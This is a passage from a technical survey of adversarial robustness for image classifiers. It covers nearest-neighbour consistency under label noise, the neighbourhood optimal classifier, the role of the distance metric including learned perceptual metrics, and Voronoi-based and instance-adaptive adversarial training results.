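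$$k > \frac{m\log n}{\Delta^2}.$$

The larger requirement, $\sqrt{mn\log n}/\Delta$, comes from using a deviation of $\sqrt{n\,m\log n}$ for every neighbourhood, however few data points it contains. The proof by Wang and colleagues uses a smaller deviation for neighbourhoods with fewer points, so it appears to need only the smaller $k$. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later confirmed, for a closely related goal, that $k$ only has to grow faster than $\log n$.

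Wang and colleagues also propose a way to keep using 1-NN. They first take a vote among each data point's nearest neighbours, with the number of neighbours proportional to $\log n$. They keep a data point if its label matches a clear majority and all data points within a chosen distance have the same clear majority label. They then remove as few of the other points as possible to separate the classes, and run 1-NN on what remains. This goes further than adversarial pruning, which separates the classes but does not check which of two conflicting labels is more common among nearby points.

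### Classifiers that reproduce wrong labels

*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) extends the problem from nearest neighbours to any classifier that reproduces all its training labels, including the wrong ones. Large networks often do this without losing much accuracy on new data.

In their model, there are two classes and each training label is wrong with probability $\nu$. Let $Q$ be the number of balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ needed to cover every input that can occur. If

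$$n \ge \frac{8Q}{\nu}\log\frac{2Q}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, an attacker can make the classifier return the wrong class for at least a quarter of inputs. (Here $\delta$ is a small probability and not a distance.) With this much data, every ball that holds a reasonable share of the probability is likely to contain a mislabelled data point. Two inputs in the same ball are at most $\epsilon$ apart, so an attacker who starts in the ball can reach that data point, where the classifier repeats the wrong label.

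The bound is loose even in one dimension. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 10% noise, ten balls cover the range, and the theorem requires about 4,800 data points for 95% certainty. But 1-NN would already be highly vulnerable with 100 data points, because a typical input would have about 20 within 0.1, and the chance that all 20 have the right label is only 12%.

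In high dimensions, the required amount of data is too large to collect. For all possible MNIST-sized images at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.2, the required number of examples has more than 500 digits. No theorem about arbitrary classifiers can avoid this requirement entirely. Paleka and Sanyal show that for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier reproduces $1.01^m$ noisy labels and still has an adversarial risk close to zero, because the data points are far apart.

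Yet in earlier experiments, networks trained on 50,000 MNIST images became much more vulnerable when some labels were wrong. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to the kinds of functions that networks tend to learn. They also found that human labelling mistakes reduced robustness less than random errors at the same rate, so a calculation that assumes random noise may overstate the harm in real data.

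### The neighbourhood optimal classifier

The neighbourhood optimal classifier is the ideal reference of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, which gives each input the Bayes label of the nearest input that can occur. Let $\mu^+$ be the set of possible inputs where label 1 has a probability of at least one half, and $\mu^-$ the set of all other possible inputs. In symbols, the classifier is

$$g_{\text{nb}}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(x,\mu^+) \le d(x,\mu^-), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

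It is, in effect, 1-NN with complete coverage and no label noise.

Its robustness regions vary in size. For a possible input $x$ with one clearly more probable class, let $\mu_{\text{other}}$ be the set of possible inputs where the other class is at least as probable. The region is

$$V_x = \{x' : d(x,x') < d(x',\mu_{\text{other}})\}.$$

If class A fills the interval from 0 to 1 and class B fills the interval from 3 to 4, the region of the input 1 contains everything below 2, and the region of the input 0 contains everything below 1.5. The classifier gives the same answer throughout each region, so an attacker confined to these regions cannot lower its accuracy below that of the Bayes classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no classifier can reach the same accuracy if some regions are enlarged and none loses any points, because an enlarged region would overlap the region of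 an input with the other label.

This does not guarantee robustness at any particular radius. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* gives an example in which the more probable class alternates in strips so narrow that an attacker can always reach the next one. The Bayes classifier, and therefore the neighbourhood optimal classifier, has an astuteness of zero there, while a constant classifier has an astuteness of one half.

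A finite sample never determines the boundary exactly, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use slightly smaller regions to define convergence:

$$V_x^{\kappa} = \{x' : d(x,x') < \kappa\, d(x',\mu_{\text{other}})\}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the region around the input 1 ends at about 1.67 instead of 2. A learning method is neighbourhood consistent if, for every distribution and every $\kappa$, the share of inputs $x$ where its classifier is correct throughout $V_x^\kappa$ approaches the accuracy of the Bayes classifier.

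**Nearest neighbours.** $k$ has to grow faster than $\log n$ but more slowly than $n$. The earlier example, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\eta(x) = x$, shows why growth in proportion to $\log n$ is too slow. Just below 0.5, the data contain on the order of $n/k$ separate groups of $k$ neighbours. Each group has a wrong majority with probability roughly $e^{-ck}$, where $c$ is close to zero near 0.5. If $k = C\log n$, this probability is $n^{-cC}$. Close enough to 0.5, $cC$ is below 1, so the number of groups grows faster than the probability shrinks. Some group then almost certainly has a wrong majority, and a fixed share of inputs have regions that contain it.

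**Kernel classifiers** predict the class with the largest total weight, where each data point's weight falls with its distance from the input divided by a bandwidth $h$. They are neighbourhood consistent if the weight falls faster than any power of the distance and $h$ shrinks slowly enough. For example, an input outside the data might be at distance 1 from a cluster of class A and 1.1 from a cluster of class B. With exponential weights, a class B point has $e^{-0.1/h}$ times the weight of a class A point, and this ratio goes to zero as $h$ shrinks. With inverse-square weights, the ratio is 0.83 for every $h$, so the classifier predicts class B whenever its cluster has more than 1.21 times as many points.

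In a test with 20% label noise, a kernel with exponential weights approached the highest possible astuteness, 0.8, for $\kappa$ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A kernel with polynomial weights did not, although its accuracy seemed to converge.

A histogram classifier divides the space into cells and takes a majority vote in each. Its accuracy can converge to that of the Bayes classifier without the classifier being neighbourhood consistent, because it gives every empty cell a default label. For example, suppose that class A fills the interval from 0 to 0.25 and class B the interval from 0.5 to 1, with half of the data in each. If the default label is B, the gap between the classes is labelled B, and every class A input within 0.1 of the edge at 0.25 is not robust at radius 0.1. The histogram's astuteness is then 0.8 however much data there is, while the astuteness of 1-NN approaches 1.

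### A different radius for each data point

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, independently arrived at nearly the same ideal classifier and used it to define a loss. (The published version of 2022 has the title *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*.)

They first ask how much harm a fixed radius does. Their margin rate $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that an input lies within $t$ of a point to which the ideal classifier, here $g_{\text{nb}}$, assigns a different label. If $\Phi(t)$ is small, the classifier with the best SAA at radius $t$ has an ordinary error at most $\Phi(t)$ above the Bayes classifier's, and the SAA of $g_{\text{nb}}$ is at most $\Phi(t)$ below the best. In Kim and Wang's unit square, $\Phi(0.1)$ is 20%, while the actual differences for $p = 0.6$ are 8 percentage points in accuracy and 4 in SAA.

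With noisy labels, the two classifiers can have similar losses and still disagree on much of the data. Suppose that label 1 has a probability of 0.51 on one half of the inputs and 0.49 on the other. The Bayes classifier is then only one percentage point more accurate than a constant classifier, although the two disagree on half of all inputs. If more than about 2% of inputs lie within $t$ of the Bayes classifier's boundary, the constant classifier has the higher SAA.

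Chowdhury and Urner illustrate the opposite problem, a radius that is too small where the classes are far apart, with four data points in the plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) belong to one class, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) to the other. The two left points are 0.2 apart, which limits the radius to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 keeps that distance from all four points. However, it is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), while a boundary that rises on the right could stay about 0.55 from both points there.

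Their adaptive robust loss therefore takes the radius from the ideal classifier. Let $B^f(x)$ be the largest ball around $x$ in which $f$ gives a single answer. The loss at an input $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\ell^{\text{ar}}(f,x,y) = \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x) \ne y \text{ or } B^{g_{\text{nb}}}(x) \not\subseteq B^{f}(x)\bigr].$$

A classifier must be correct at $x$ and keep its prediction stable at least as far from $x$ as $g_{\text{nb}}$ does. For $g_{\text{nb}}$ itself, the loss under this requirement equals the ordinary loss, so the requirement does not conflict with accuracy.

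Computing the loss requires the true distribution, so Chowdhury and Urner also give a version that needs only labelled data. For a data point $x_i$, let $\rho_S(x_i)$ be the distance to the nearest data point with a different label. The empirical loss is the share of data points for which $f$ does not return the data point's own label everywhere within $c\,\rho_S(x_i)$, for a chosen constant $c$. If $c \le 1/2$, the radii of two data points with different labels add up to no more than the distance between them, so their balls cannot overlap. (The balls do not include their edges.)

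For the data set with class A points at 0 and 1 and a class B point at 3, $c = 1/2$ gives radii of 1.5, 1 and 1. The empirical loss is zero for a classifier with its boundary at 2, 2/3 for one at 1.2 and 1/3 for one at 2.6. The boundary at 2 is therefore the best of the three under the empirical loss, as it is under VAA, but the empirical loss does not need a global $\epsilon$.

1-NN has a loss of zero for $c \le 1/2$, because every input in the ball around a data point is closer to that point than to any data point with a different label. The labels that the loss requires are therefore correct wherever 1-NN's are. Label noise can make the balls too small to be useful. A mislabelled neighbour makes a data point's ball very small, and in dense noisy data most radii shrink towards zero, so the loss measures little more than ordinary accuracy on the data. The loss also does not measure resistance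 to an attacker with a fixed $\epsilon$, since a classifier only has to withstand tiny perturbations of a data point that is close to another class.

Chowdhury and Urner prove that adding random points from these balls to the training data preserves the convergence of 1-NN when the labels contain no noise. The theorem's sample size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the unit square, it takes about 4.2 million data points to guarantee an error of at most 10% with 95% certainty.

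Experiments with small networks used $c = 2/3$, which is above the limit that guarantees no conflicts. On synthetic data from wave-shaped curves, the ordinary error fell from 10.4% to 3.8% and the adaptive loss from 28.8% to 14.0%. On six small real data sets, the ordinary error was at least as low as with any fixed radius tested, but on two of them the adaptive loss was higher than without added data. The experiments estimated the adaptive loss from random points in each ball, ten per ball on the synthetic data, so an attacker could find errors that this test misses.

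### Conditions for a correct nearest label

In the table, $r$ is the reach, $\epsilon$ is the attacker's radius, and $n$ is the number of data points.

| Method | Labels | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | exact | every possible input has a data point closer than $2(r-\epsilon)$ | right on the whole epsilon-tube |
| Correct within $r$ of each data point | exact | every possible input has a data point within $r-\epsilon$ | right on the whole epsilon-tube |
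| $k$-nearest neighbours, fixed $k$ | noisy | $n$ grows without limit | robustness radius falls to zero |
| $k$-nearest neighbours, growing $k$ | noisy | $k$ grows faster than $\log n$ and more slowly than $n$ | approaches the neighbourhood optimal classifier |
| Balls of radius $c\,\rho_S$ | exact | $c \le 1/2$, and the coverage condition for 1-NN | required labels are true within the epsilon-tube |

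## The choice of distance metric

The metric determines which data point is nearest, so it can change whether the nearest one has the right label. Suppose class A has a data point at (3, 3), class B has one at (0, 4), and an attacker has moved a data point to the origin. The class B point is nearer to the origin in Euclidean distance (4 versus about 4.24), but the class A point is nearer in L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any coordinate (3 versus 4).

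| Metric | Distance to (3, 3), class A | Distance to (0, 4), class B | Label of the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_0$ | 2 | 1 | B |
| $l_1$ | 6 | 4 | B |
| $l_2$ | 4.24 | 4 | B |
| $l_\infty$ | 3 | 4 | A |

Once the data are fixed, the metric determines every label that VAA requires. These labels depend only on the order of the distances. Replacing $d$ with $\sqrt{d}$, which is also a metric, leaves every Voronoi cell unchanged, and VAA at radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ under the new metric equals VAA at $\epsilon$ under the old one. SAA depends less on the metric, because it always requires the original label and uses $d$ only to decide which inputs to test.

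At benchmark radii, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ should give the same labels on CIFAR-10. An input within 8/255 of a training image in $l_\infty$ is within 1.74 of it in $l_2$. Dai and colleagues found that at an $l_2$ radius of 2, conflicts between training images force no error, so images from different classes are more than 4 apart in $l_2$, except perhaps for pairs too rare to affect their figures. The input is therefore closer to its original image than to any image from another class under both metrics. But at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1, the $l_2$ size of a perturbation can reach 5.5, so this argument no longer works.

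### Cells that are not convex

The Euclidean metric is unusual in having convex cells. Reem (2013), in *Topological properties of sets represented by an inequality involving distances*, notes that among all norms, only Euclidean ones give convex cells for every pair of points. (A Euclidean norm here is any norm that comes from an inner product, so stretching or rotating the axes is allowed.)

With data points at (0, 0) and (8, 4), the inputs (3, 4) and (9, −6) both belong to the cell of (0, 0) under $l_\infty$, but their midpoint (6, −1) belongs to the cell of (8, 4). The input (3, 4) is 4 from (0, 0) and 5 from (8, 4), and (9, −6) is 9 from (0, 0) and 10 from (8, 4). The midpoint is 6 from (0, 0) and 5 from (8, 4).

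This affects the attack used to estimate VAA, because projecting onto a cell is no longer a convex problem. But the cells of any norm are still star-shaped, which means that the straight line from the data point to any input in its cell stays inside the cell. *Voronoi Cells of Lattices with Respect to Arbitrary Norms* (2015) derives this from the same property of the half-spaces. Let $x'$ be closer to $x$ than to $z$, and let $p$ lie on the line from $x$ to $x'$. Then

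$$\|p-x\| = \|x'-x\| - \|x'-p\| < \|x'-z\| - \|x'-p\| \le \|p-z\|,$$

so $p$ is also closer to $x$. The ball is star-shaped around $x$ too. An attack that steps out of the permitted region can therefore go back along the straight line towards $x$ until it is inside again. This is cruder than a projection but works for every norm.

### Ties that fill an area

Under $l_\infty$, the inputs equally far from two data points can fill a whole region. The input (1, 5) is at distance 5 from both (0, 0) and (2, 0), because the vertical difference is the largest for each. Moving to (1.2, 5.1) changes both distances to 5.1, so the tie remains. The ties fill two wedges,

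$$|y| \ge 1 + |x-1|,$$

one above the data points and one below.

VAA does not test either wedge. At $\epsilon = 5$, the balls around the two data points cover an area of 120, and the wedges take up 32 of it, or 27%. As $\epsilon$ grows, their share approaches one half. If (0, 0) is in class A and (2, 0) in class B, a classifier can assign any class to points in the wedges, even a third class, and still have a VAA of 1.

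Reem proves that such "fat" boundaries cannot occur under uniformly convex norms, which include every $l_p$ norm with $1 < p < \infty$. Kim and colleagues state in their published paper that data points almost never lie on the Voronoi boundary. They limit this claim to the same range of $p$, which excludes $l_\infty$, the metric used in the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

Jal and Jochemko (2023), in *Polyhedral Combinatorics of Bisectors*, give a criterion due to Criado, Joswig and Santos for norms whose unit ball has flat faces. The points equidistant from two given points fill a region of full dimension exactly when the difference between the two given points is parallel to one of these faces. The unit ball of $l_\infty$ is a cube, so this happens exactly when the two given points share at least one coordinate. For $l_1$ in the plane, it happens exactly when their horizontal and vertical differences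 are equal in size.

Two points with random real coordinates would almost never share a coordinate, but pixels have only 256 possible values. If these values were evenly spread and independent, two CIFAR-10 images would match in about 12 of their 3,072 values on average, and nearly every pair would have a region of ties. Such a region affects VAA only where no third image is nearer. Every point in it is also at least half the distance between the two images away from each of them. Training images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so no point within 8/255 of a training image can be equally close to one from another class.

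At large radii, ties can have absurd results. Suppose that the corner pixel is black in every image of a set of handwritten digits. If an attacker turns that pixel white in one image, the $l_\infty$ distance from the altered image to every image in the set is 1, the largest possible. All the data points are equally near, so VAA does not test the altered image at any radius, although anyone can still read the digit.

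Using $l_{100}$ would avoid the ties, and it differs from $l_\infty$ by at most 8.4% in 3,072 dimensions. Under this metric, (1.2, 5) is closer to (2, 0) than to (0, 0), but by less than $10^{-60}$, which is too small a difference to justify a label. It would be better to require a label only when all the nearest data points share it, and to report how many inputs have no label because of conflicting ties.

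### When the classifier and the oracle measure distance differently

Even a metric without ties may not match the way people judge similarity. A picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, looks almost the same after a shift of one pixel, but every pixel value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is therefore the largest possible for pictures of that size.

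Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, therefore measure perturbations with the distance that an oracle would use. The oracle $o$ is a source of true labels, such as a group of human annotators. They assume that both the classifier $f$ and the oracle first turn an input into a list of features and then choose a class from those features. Let $D_f(x,x')$ be the distance between two inputs in the classifier's features, and $D_o(x,x')$ the distance in the oracle's. An input $x'$ is adversarial if

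$$f(x') \ne f(x), \qquad o(x') = o(x), \qquad D_o(x,x') < \delta.$$

The first two conditions resemble Suggala and colleagues' definition, except that $f$ need not classify $x$ correctly. The main difference is that the oracle also determines the size of the perturbation.

Their main theorem covers classifiers that are continuous almost everywhere, meaning that nearly every input has a neighbourhood under $D_f$ in which the prediction is constant. Such a classifier is what they call "strong-robust" if and only if inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the classifier. The "if" direction is straightforward, because when a small $D_o$ implies a small $D_f$, an attacker who stays close to $x$ for the oracle also stays in the neighbourhood where $f$ gives the same answer.

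The condition fails when the classifier uses a feature that the oracle ignores. Suppose the true class depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive, and $x_2$ usually has the same sign. A classifier that checks whether $x_1 + x_2$ is positive may be very accurate. But an attacker can flip its prediction by moving (1, 1) to (1, −3), which changes the sum from 2 to −2. The oracle's distance $D_o$ between these inputs is zero, since only $x_2$ has changed. Strictly, $D_o$ is a pseudometric, because it can be zero for two different inputs.

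Wang, Gao and Qi distinguish four cases.

| Features that the classifier extracts | Strong-robust | Can be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| exactly those the oracle uses | yes | yes |
| all of those and some unnecessary ones | no | yes |
| only some of those | yes | no |
| some of those and some unnecessary ones | no | no |

The verdicts of "no" on robustness are too strong, because a classifier can extract an unnecessary feature and then give it a weight of zero, so that changing the feature has no effect. The constant classifier, the paper's example of a trivial robust model, is robust whatever features it extracts. A large $D_f$ means that the prediction can change, not that it will, so the "only if" half of the theorem needs the further assumption that the final step uses every feature.

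They also conclude that "norm doesn't matter" when the classifier and the oracle use the same features, because a sequence of inputs that approaches $x$ in one norm approaches it in every other. This is true for vanishingly small perturbations. But the neighbourhood in which a prediction is constant can be arbitrarily small near the decision boundary, so the result doesn't show that the choice of norm is irrelevant at a fixed radius.

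For example, suppose a classifier returns "bright" if the average of an image's 3,072 numbers exceeds 0.5, and an image has an average of 0.52. Lowering every number by slightly more than 0.02 changes the answer, so the image fails at the $l_\infty$ benchmark radius of 8/255. The same change has a Euclidean size of about 1.11, and no smaller one changes the answer, so the image passes at the Euclidean benchmark radius of 0.5.

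In a reference-free definition, $d$ replaces $D_o$. Under the framework of Wang, Gao and Qi, this substitution assumes that inputs close under $d$ are also close for whoever supplies the true labels. Labelled data points alone cannot confirm this, because the assumption also applies to the inputs between them.

### A metric chosen after training

An evaluator may not know which perturbations an attacker will use. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task that a small classifier can solve robustly if the metric is known during training, but not if the metric is chosen afterwards.

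Their metrics count the features that differ, with a weight for each:

$$\Delta_w(x,z) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_i \ne z_i].$$

The attacker may make any change with a total weight below 1. A feature with weight 1 is protected, since changing it alone brings the total to 1. All other features have weight $1/n$, so the attacker can change all of them. Each metric in the family corresponds to a different set of protected features.

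The simplest version has three features, each of which encrypts the same bit, the true class, under a different secret key. Under the metric, the attacker can replace one feature but cannot change the other two.

- If the learner knows the metric, it stores the key to one protected feature. The classifier decrypts that feature and is always right.
- If the learner does not know the metric but has room for all three keys, the classifier decrypts everything and takes a majority vote. The attacker can change only one of the three votes.
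- If the learner has room for only one key and the attacker chooses the metric later, the attacker picks one that leaves this feature unprotected and replaces it with an encryption of the opposite bit. The classifier cannot read the other two features, so it returns the wrong class.

The full construction has $n$ features, more than half of them protected, and each secret key has $\ell$ bits. Döttling and colleagues use a form of encryption in which part of a key is useless, so a model cannot save space by storing fragments. The attacker can encrypt bits without the secret keys, and finds which features matter by flipping them one at a time and checking whether the classifier's accuracy changes. A model with fewer than $n\ell/2$ bits must depend on fewer than half of the features, so some metric in the family leaves every feature the model depends on open to attack.

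For $n = 10^4$ and $\ell = 10^{10}$, robustness requires a model of about $10^{10}$ bits if the metric is known, while the bound for an unknown metric is $5 \times 10^{13}$ bits. The paper's example uses a lower figure, $2.5 \times 10^{12}$. A model with all the keys has $10^{14}$ bits and is robust under every metric in the family.

Döttling and colleagues conclude that, for such tasks, a robust model essentially has to include the entire training data, as the 1-NN classifier does. If an attacker perturbs a stored data point, the protected features still match that point and no other, so the original is the nearest under every metric in the family. VAA requires the true class at each perturbed point, and 1-NN returns it, so 1-NN is perfectly robust on its training data. But a new sample consists of fresh encryptions that match no stored point. All the stored points are then equally far away,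 and its prediction is no better than a guess.

Cryptographic tasks like this one are artificial, and the result does not imply that image classifiers face the same limit. For $l_p$ norms, Döttling and colleagues cite a training method by Croce and Hein that gives provable robustness under every norm with $p \ge 1$ at once. But they cite experiments by Sharma and Chen in which changing the metric broke an existing defence. A good score under one metric is therefore weak evidence of robustness under another unless training covered both.

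### Metrics learned from human judgements

If simple norms match human vision poorly, one can train a metric to match it better. The best-known example is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). LPIPS passes two images through a trained image network and compares the network's internal outputs, layer by layer. Zhang and colleagues set the comparison's weights using people's judgements of which of two distorted images looked more like an original. LPIPS agreed with new judgements more often than pixel-by-pixel distances did.

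The proof that VAA equals SAA at small radii uses the triangle inequality. LPIPS as originally defined can violate this inequality because it adds up squared differences. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Taking the square root of LPIPS fixes this without changing which data point is nearest.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of all the weighted internal outputs for $x$. The repaired distance is then $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|$, which is Euclidean in feature space. The cells therefore have flat edges in that space, and an evaluator can easily check whether an image lies in one. In pixel space, however, a cell can have any shape and may consist of separate pieces, so even the retreat along a straight line is no longer guaranteed to work.

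Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a distance of this kind to limit attacks during training. In their study with human participants, it correlated well with how visible people found adversarial perturbations. They tested their networks on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet against five kinds of attack that they had not used in training. Their networks withstood all five attacks on more than twice as many images as the next best model. This supports the choice of metric, because a network trained only on $l_\infty$ perturbations, for example, often fails against small rotations or changes of colour.

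But a learned metric is itself a neural network, and an attacker can fool it. An imperceptible perturbation can make two similar images far apart under the metric, and a search can find images that look different but have almost the same features. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues found that small perturbations defeated image filters based on standard perceptual metrics. They built more robust metrics by adversarially fine-tuning CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. After further training on human judgements, these metrics matched the best existing ones on unperturbed images and were much more robust to attack.

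Robustness of this kind is usually measured for small pixel changes, which again raises the problem of choosing a metric. To test whether the metric is reliable, an evaluator needs a simpler one, such as $l_\infty$, to decide which changes ought to be small.

### Does a learned metric bring back the reference model?

Kim and colleagues explicitly allow $d$ to be a learned metric, and one can argue that this does not bring back a reference model. A perceptual metric does not return a class, and the human judgements behind LPIPS are about how similar images are, not what they show. The labels still come from the data points. If everyone uses the same published weights, the metric is as reproducible as Euclidean distance. Using Euclidean distance also means making a substantive assumption about which inputs are alike, and for images that assumption is poor.

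Measuring distance with a network's features makes the labels VAA requires depend on how that network was trained. Retraining it with a different architecture or random starting point changes the features, so some perturbed inputs get a different nearest data point and a different required label. Kim and colleagues object to approximations of the Bayes classifier for the same reason. Class labels can also influence the metric, because the networks inside many perceptual metrics were first trained to classify photographs.

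The case against a learned metric is stronger for VAA than for SAA. Reproducibility does not distinguish a learned metric from a reference model, since one can publish the weights of a reference classifier too. In SAA, a learned metric changes which inputs the attacker may use, but the required label is always that of the original data point, so no trained model supplies it.

Even SAA becomes circular if the metric uses the features of the classifier under test. Laidlaw and colleagues include this option in training, where the network's own features limit the attack. Suppose that $f$ chooses the class $i$ with the highest score $w_i\cdot\phi(x)$, and that the metric is the distance between these same features. An attacker limited to a distance of $\epsilon$ can then change the difference between the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ by at most

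$$\|w_i - w_j\|\,\epsilon.$$

Every data point that $f$ classifies correctly by a larger margin than this passes automatically, even if a small pixel change could easily make the network misclassify it. If such a change moves the features a long way, it is a large perturbation under the metric, so the test excludes it. An evaluator who uses a learned metric should therefore at least take the metric from a different network and fix it before seeing the classifier.

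## Experiments with nearest-neighbour and Voronoi-constrained models

So far, researchers have used data-based regions to train classifiers, not to score them. They measured accuracy against attacks within a ball of fixed size and counted the original label as correct. Their results show whether such regions help in training but test the definitions only indirectly.

### Training inside Voronoi regions

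Adversarial training usually follows a method by Madry and colleagues. An attack searches the ball around each training image for an input with a high loss, and the network learns to give that input the image's label. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replaced the ball with a Voronoi region, which is larger where the other classes are farther away. They therefore did not have to choose a radius.

The region can be too large because only the ten nearest training points from each other class limit it. Suppose a class A point is at 0 on a number line, and class B has ten points between 1 and 2 and an eleventh at −3. The eleventh point does not limit the region, and −3 is closer to 0 than to any of those ten. The region therefore includes −3, so the training objective requires the label A at a class B data point. An attack that moves in small steps from 0 may never reach −3.

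The attack takes gradient steps away from the training image. If a step would bring the input closer to one of the listed points than to the original image, the attack stops and keeps the last permitted input. This is faster than projecting onto the region, and it works under $l_\infty$, where the region may not be convex. But it can end the search early. With a class A training image at (1, 1) and a listed class B point at (2, 1), a step from (1.4, 1) to (1.6, 1.3) would cross the edge at $x = 1.5$, so the attack stops at (1.4, 1). Projection would let the attack continue along the edge, where the loss may be higher.

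On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared their network with the one Madry and colleagues had trained at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.3. The two were about equally robust up to that radius. At 0.4, the Voronoi-trained network had 76.3% accuracy under attack and the other 2.6%. To compare all radii at once, they used the normalised area under the accuracy curve,

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{acc}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon,$$

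which is the average accuracy over all radii up to the largest one tested. It was 0.81 for the Voronoi-trained network and 0.67 for the other.

The result at 0.4 is partly due to the choice of comparison, since Madry and colleagues had trained their network only for perturbations up to 0.3. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore trained another network with balls of radius 0.4. After 150 passes through the training data, this network had an area of 0.76, which closed about two thirds of the gap. However, it was less robust than the Voronoi-trained network below 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply above 0.4.

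On CIFAR-10, the area was 0.29 for both methods. The Voronoi-trained network was more robust to large perturbations but less accurate on unperturbed images.

They also tested small networks on the two parallel squares from their coverage theorems, with 450 training points. The table gives the average area over 20 training runs.

| Codimension | Training in balls | Training in Voronoi regions |
|---|---|---|
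| 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Both methods lost 0.07 as the codimension grew, and the gap between them stayed at 0.05, although the theorems suggest that balls should do worse in higher codimension because they cover less of the space around the squares. Something other than the shape of the region must also have made the networks less robust. In high codimension, increasing the number of training points to 6,498 made the ball-trained networks only slightly more robust.

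All these figures come from two fairly weak attacks, one that takes a single gradient step and one that takes several small steps. Stronger attacks can give much lower accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method on CIFAR-10 reaches 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack. A similar drop would leave most of the lead over 2.6% at radius 0.4, but it could easily reverse the small lead over the retrained network. No one seems to have retested the Voronoi-trained networks with AutoAttack, which appeared a year later.

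### A separate radius for each training image

Another way to avoid a single radius is to keep the ball but adjust its size for each image. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) want each ball to be as large as possible without containing images of another class. They cannot observe this radius, so they estimate it from the network's mistakes.

Once per pass through the data, their method attacks each image at slightly more than its current radius. If the network still gives the right label, the larger radius becomes the target. Otherwise, the method tries the current radius, and if the network fails there too, a slightly smaller radius becomes the target. The stored radius then moves part of the way to the target. For example, if an image has a radius of 8/255 and the network still classifies it correctly at 10/255, moving a tenth of the way gives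 8.2/255. Training starts with about ten passes at a fixed radius, because an untrained network makes so many mistakes that all the radii would quickly shrink.

As in SENSE, the network being trained determines the limits of the attack. A small radius can mean that another class is close, or just that the network classifies this image poorly. Chowdhury and Urner's radius avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on the distance to the nearest data point with a different label.

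Balaji and colleagues justify their method by arguing that balls of radius 8/255 around CIFAR-10 images from different classes overlap. Training images from different classes are more than three times too far apart for their balls to overlap. But the example given is a bird whose ball contains images of deer that are missing from the training set, so the claim is about the true classes and cannot be settled with labelled data. Balaji and colleagues also report that many images to which their method assigned small radii looked ambiguous, and that perturbations of 16/255 visibly changed the class of these images but not of those with large radii.

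The table compares fixed and adaptive radii under a 1,000-step gradient attack. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Data and test radius | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | Attacked, fixed | Attacked, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 50.99% | 62.71% | 50.89% | 61.52% |
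| ImageNet, 16/255 | 50.99% | 62.71% | 35.82% | 22.72% |

Adaptive radii made the networks more accurate on unperturbed images but slightly less robust on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, they made the networks more robust to small perturbations and less robust to large ones. The ImageNet attacks aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to withstand than an attack that may aim at any class. On both CIFAR data sets, the adaptive method also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than Balaji and colleagues obtained with fixed training radii between 1/255 and 8/255, so the gain in accuracy does not come merely from using smaller radii on average.

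Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), by Ding and colleagues, works directly with the distance from each image to the decision boundary. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) gives its objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i \text{ correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j \text{ wrong}} \ell(f_\theta(x_j), y_j),$$

where $d_\theta(x_i)$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify $x_i$. The first sum pushes the boundary away from correctly classified images until it is $d_{\max}$ away, and the second trains the network on the images it still gets wrong. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a third method, customized adversarial training, which also makes the training labels less certain to prevent overconfident predictions.

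According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), MMA was no more robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. Balaji and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed, so their method may reduce robustness by more than the table shows.

### 1-NN against adversarially trained networks

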